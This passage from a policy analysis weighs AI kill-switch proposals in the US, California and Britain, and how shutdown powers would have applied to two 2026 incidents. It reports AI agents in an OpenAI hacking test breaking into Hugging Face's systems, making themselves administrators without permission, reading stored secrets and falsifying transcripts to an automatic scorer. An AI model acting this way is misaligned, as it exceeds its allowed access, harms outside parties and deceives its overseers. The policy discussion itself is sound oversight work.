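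OpenAI would qualify as a covered company because it sells access to its models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, was also on sale, so it would count if it cost enough to develop. It is less clear whether the bill covers the research model that carried out most of the attack, because no outsider could use it. The bill can be read as covering only systems that a company offers to others, or as requiring a company that qualifies through one product to be able to shut down all its large systems, including internal ones.

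The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents were working on a test of hacking ability, so OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of that test. The government could reply that the break-in took place on Hugging Face's computers, which were not part of any test. It could also argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that this environment was no longer controlled. The bill doesn't define "other structured testing", however, which weakens the second argument.

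If the government won that argument, the remaining points would be easier to prove. The attack probably fell short of the damage threshold, but agents had made themselves administrators without permission, which looks like a system changing its operational rules. The falsified transcripts might count as concealment, depending on whether an automatic scorer is a monitoring mechanism.

Even a clear definition would have changed little in July, because the Secretary can't order a shutdown without knowing about the incident. Companies must report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. If OpenAI had counted the alert of 27 June as an incident, its report would have been due on 12 July, the day after agents first took data from Hugging Face. A useful amendment would remove the exclusion for tests that affect computers outside the test, and require companies to report such cases within a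 day.

The bill would not cover the hypothetical hacking firm either. The firm is mid-sized, so it may not earn $500 million, and it uses its agent instead of offering it to others. The developer that licensed the model to the firm might be covered but cannot stop the agent. The bill gives no power over the data centre's owner, the carriers or the utility, who control the remaining ways to stop it. Colgan and colleagues' complaint that policy proposals neglect implementation applies here. Lieu has also said that the bill as written would not affect openly released models, and that he might consider adding them to its alert system later (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu).

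### Other bills, California and Britain

Several other proposals followed in 2026. Feldgoise and colleagues cite a Senate bill, S. 5417, and another kill-switch bill by Representative Kean in the House. In mid-November they still described such requirements as proposals, some of which would also let officials order a shutdown.

| Measure | Held by | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Homeland Security, through CISA | Proposed in the House |
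| S. 5417 | US Congress | Proposed in the Senate |
| Kean's bill | US Congress | Proposed in the House |
| Executive order of 18 September 2026 | Governor of California | Issued |
| Amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | UK Parliament | Government rejects a kill switch |

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order without waiting for Congress. The order is meant to speed up independent oversight of AI and "advance the creation" of a kill switch, though it does not yet provide one. A governor can direct state agencies by executive order, but he would normally need a law to make private companies install a switch. Such a law could matter well beyond California, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters there.

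In Britain, supporters of a kill switch proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government had rejected calls for a switch by 14 September. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) quotes in its headline the argument that a country with a switch would still be defenceless against systems built in the United States.

That argument is reasonable for models that run on American servers. In June, British hospitals lost access to Fable 5 because of a decision in Washington, and a British switch could neither have caused nor prevented the loss. The argument is much weaker for a copy running in a British data centre. No American order binds the data centre's owner, and someone who has stolen a model or downloaded an open one can choose where to run it. Britain would then need its own power to order a shutdown, whoever had built the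 model.

### Settling the authority in advance

On 12 June, officials spent much of the day trying to persuade Anthropic before they sent a written order. The delay mattered little for a jailbreak that people could study for two weeks, but it would have mattered in July, when agents at OpenAI read 956 stored secrets less than three hours after the alert. If the law already specifies who may give an order and on what evidence, officials do not have to search for a legal basis, and the company's lawyers have less to dispute.

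Developers have asked for something similar. A few days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, provided there were safeguards against political favouritism. Clear authority would save the most time when a company refuses to act, but it would have saved little in July because nobody outside OpenAI knew there was anything to stop.

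Some shutdowns should not wait for an official. Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches with the safety systems in refineries and chemical plants, which automatically halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. A refinery can do this because pressure and temperature have known safe limits. Few signs of a compromised AI system are as clear. For example, it takes judgement to recognise "concealment of an intention", one of the bill's triggers, and two experts could disagree about the same transcript.

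Automatic triggers would suit events a machine can check, such as a test program contacting an address outside its approved list or an agent creating an administrator account. They could stop the program or disable the account within seconds. A person should decide whether to withdraw a model from all its customers, because neither event shows that the model's other copies are affected.

### Mistaken and abusive orders

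Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. All three were unclear in the June order, and both sides' accounts show how hard it is to recognise a mistake at the time.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that revealed minor, already known flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate. Commerce gave a different reason in its letter, saying that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might deploy the models, according to a Reuters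 report carried by the Miami Herald. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, later told Congress that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

Anthropic's later tests support its account, though the company had an obvious interest in the result. But government researchers afterwards agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If the order was a false alarm, users needlessly lost access for almost 19 days.

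Maldonado proposes a more gradual procedure. The government would tell the company about the jailbreak in confidence, give it a fixed time to repair its safeguards, and restrict the model only if that failed. Officials would also have to show that open or foreign models do not already offer the dangerous ability. This procedure suits a flaw in a product that its developer still controls. But if an agent is breaking into hospitals, each hour of notice gives it another hour of access, and the hospitals are harmed whether or not another model could have done the same. When a system is out of control, the order has to come before any argument about it, as the Kill Switch Act provides.

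A government could also use the power against a company it dislikes. Rozenshtein notes that officials had earlier tried to brand Anthropic a "supply chain risk", that the defence secretary publicly celebrated the June order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. This doesn't prove a political motive, since Anthropic had just released what was probably the most capable model for cyberattacks. But a company in that position can't easily rule out either motive when the rules are unwritten.

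The bill would help by requiring a formal finding, consultation with two other officials, a report to Congress and access to a court. Freedom of information laws would not apply to the non-public information that companies submit. That protection may lead companies to report problems more openly, which addresses Maldonado's worry that they will disclose less if the government responds with recalls. But it would also make it harder for outsiders to tell a justified order from a vindictive one. A short public statement of which of the four triggers applied would reveal few secrets and make selective use of the orders easier to spot.

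An expiry date would limit the harm from both mistakes and abuse. If every order lapsed after 72 hours unless a judge extended it, a mistaken order would keep the system offline for three days instead of 19, and the government would have to put its evidence in writing within those three days. But a dangerous system would return to service if the judge was slow or the evidence incomplete. The law could avoid that by keeping the order in force until the judge ruled, as long as the government applied in time.
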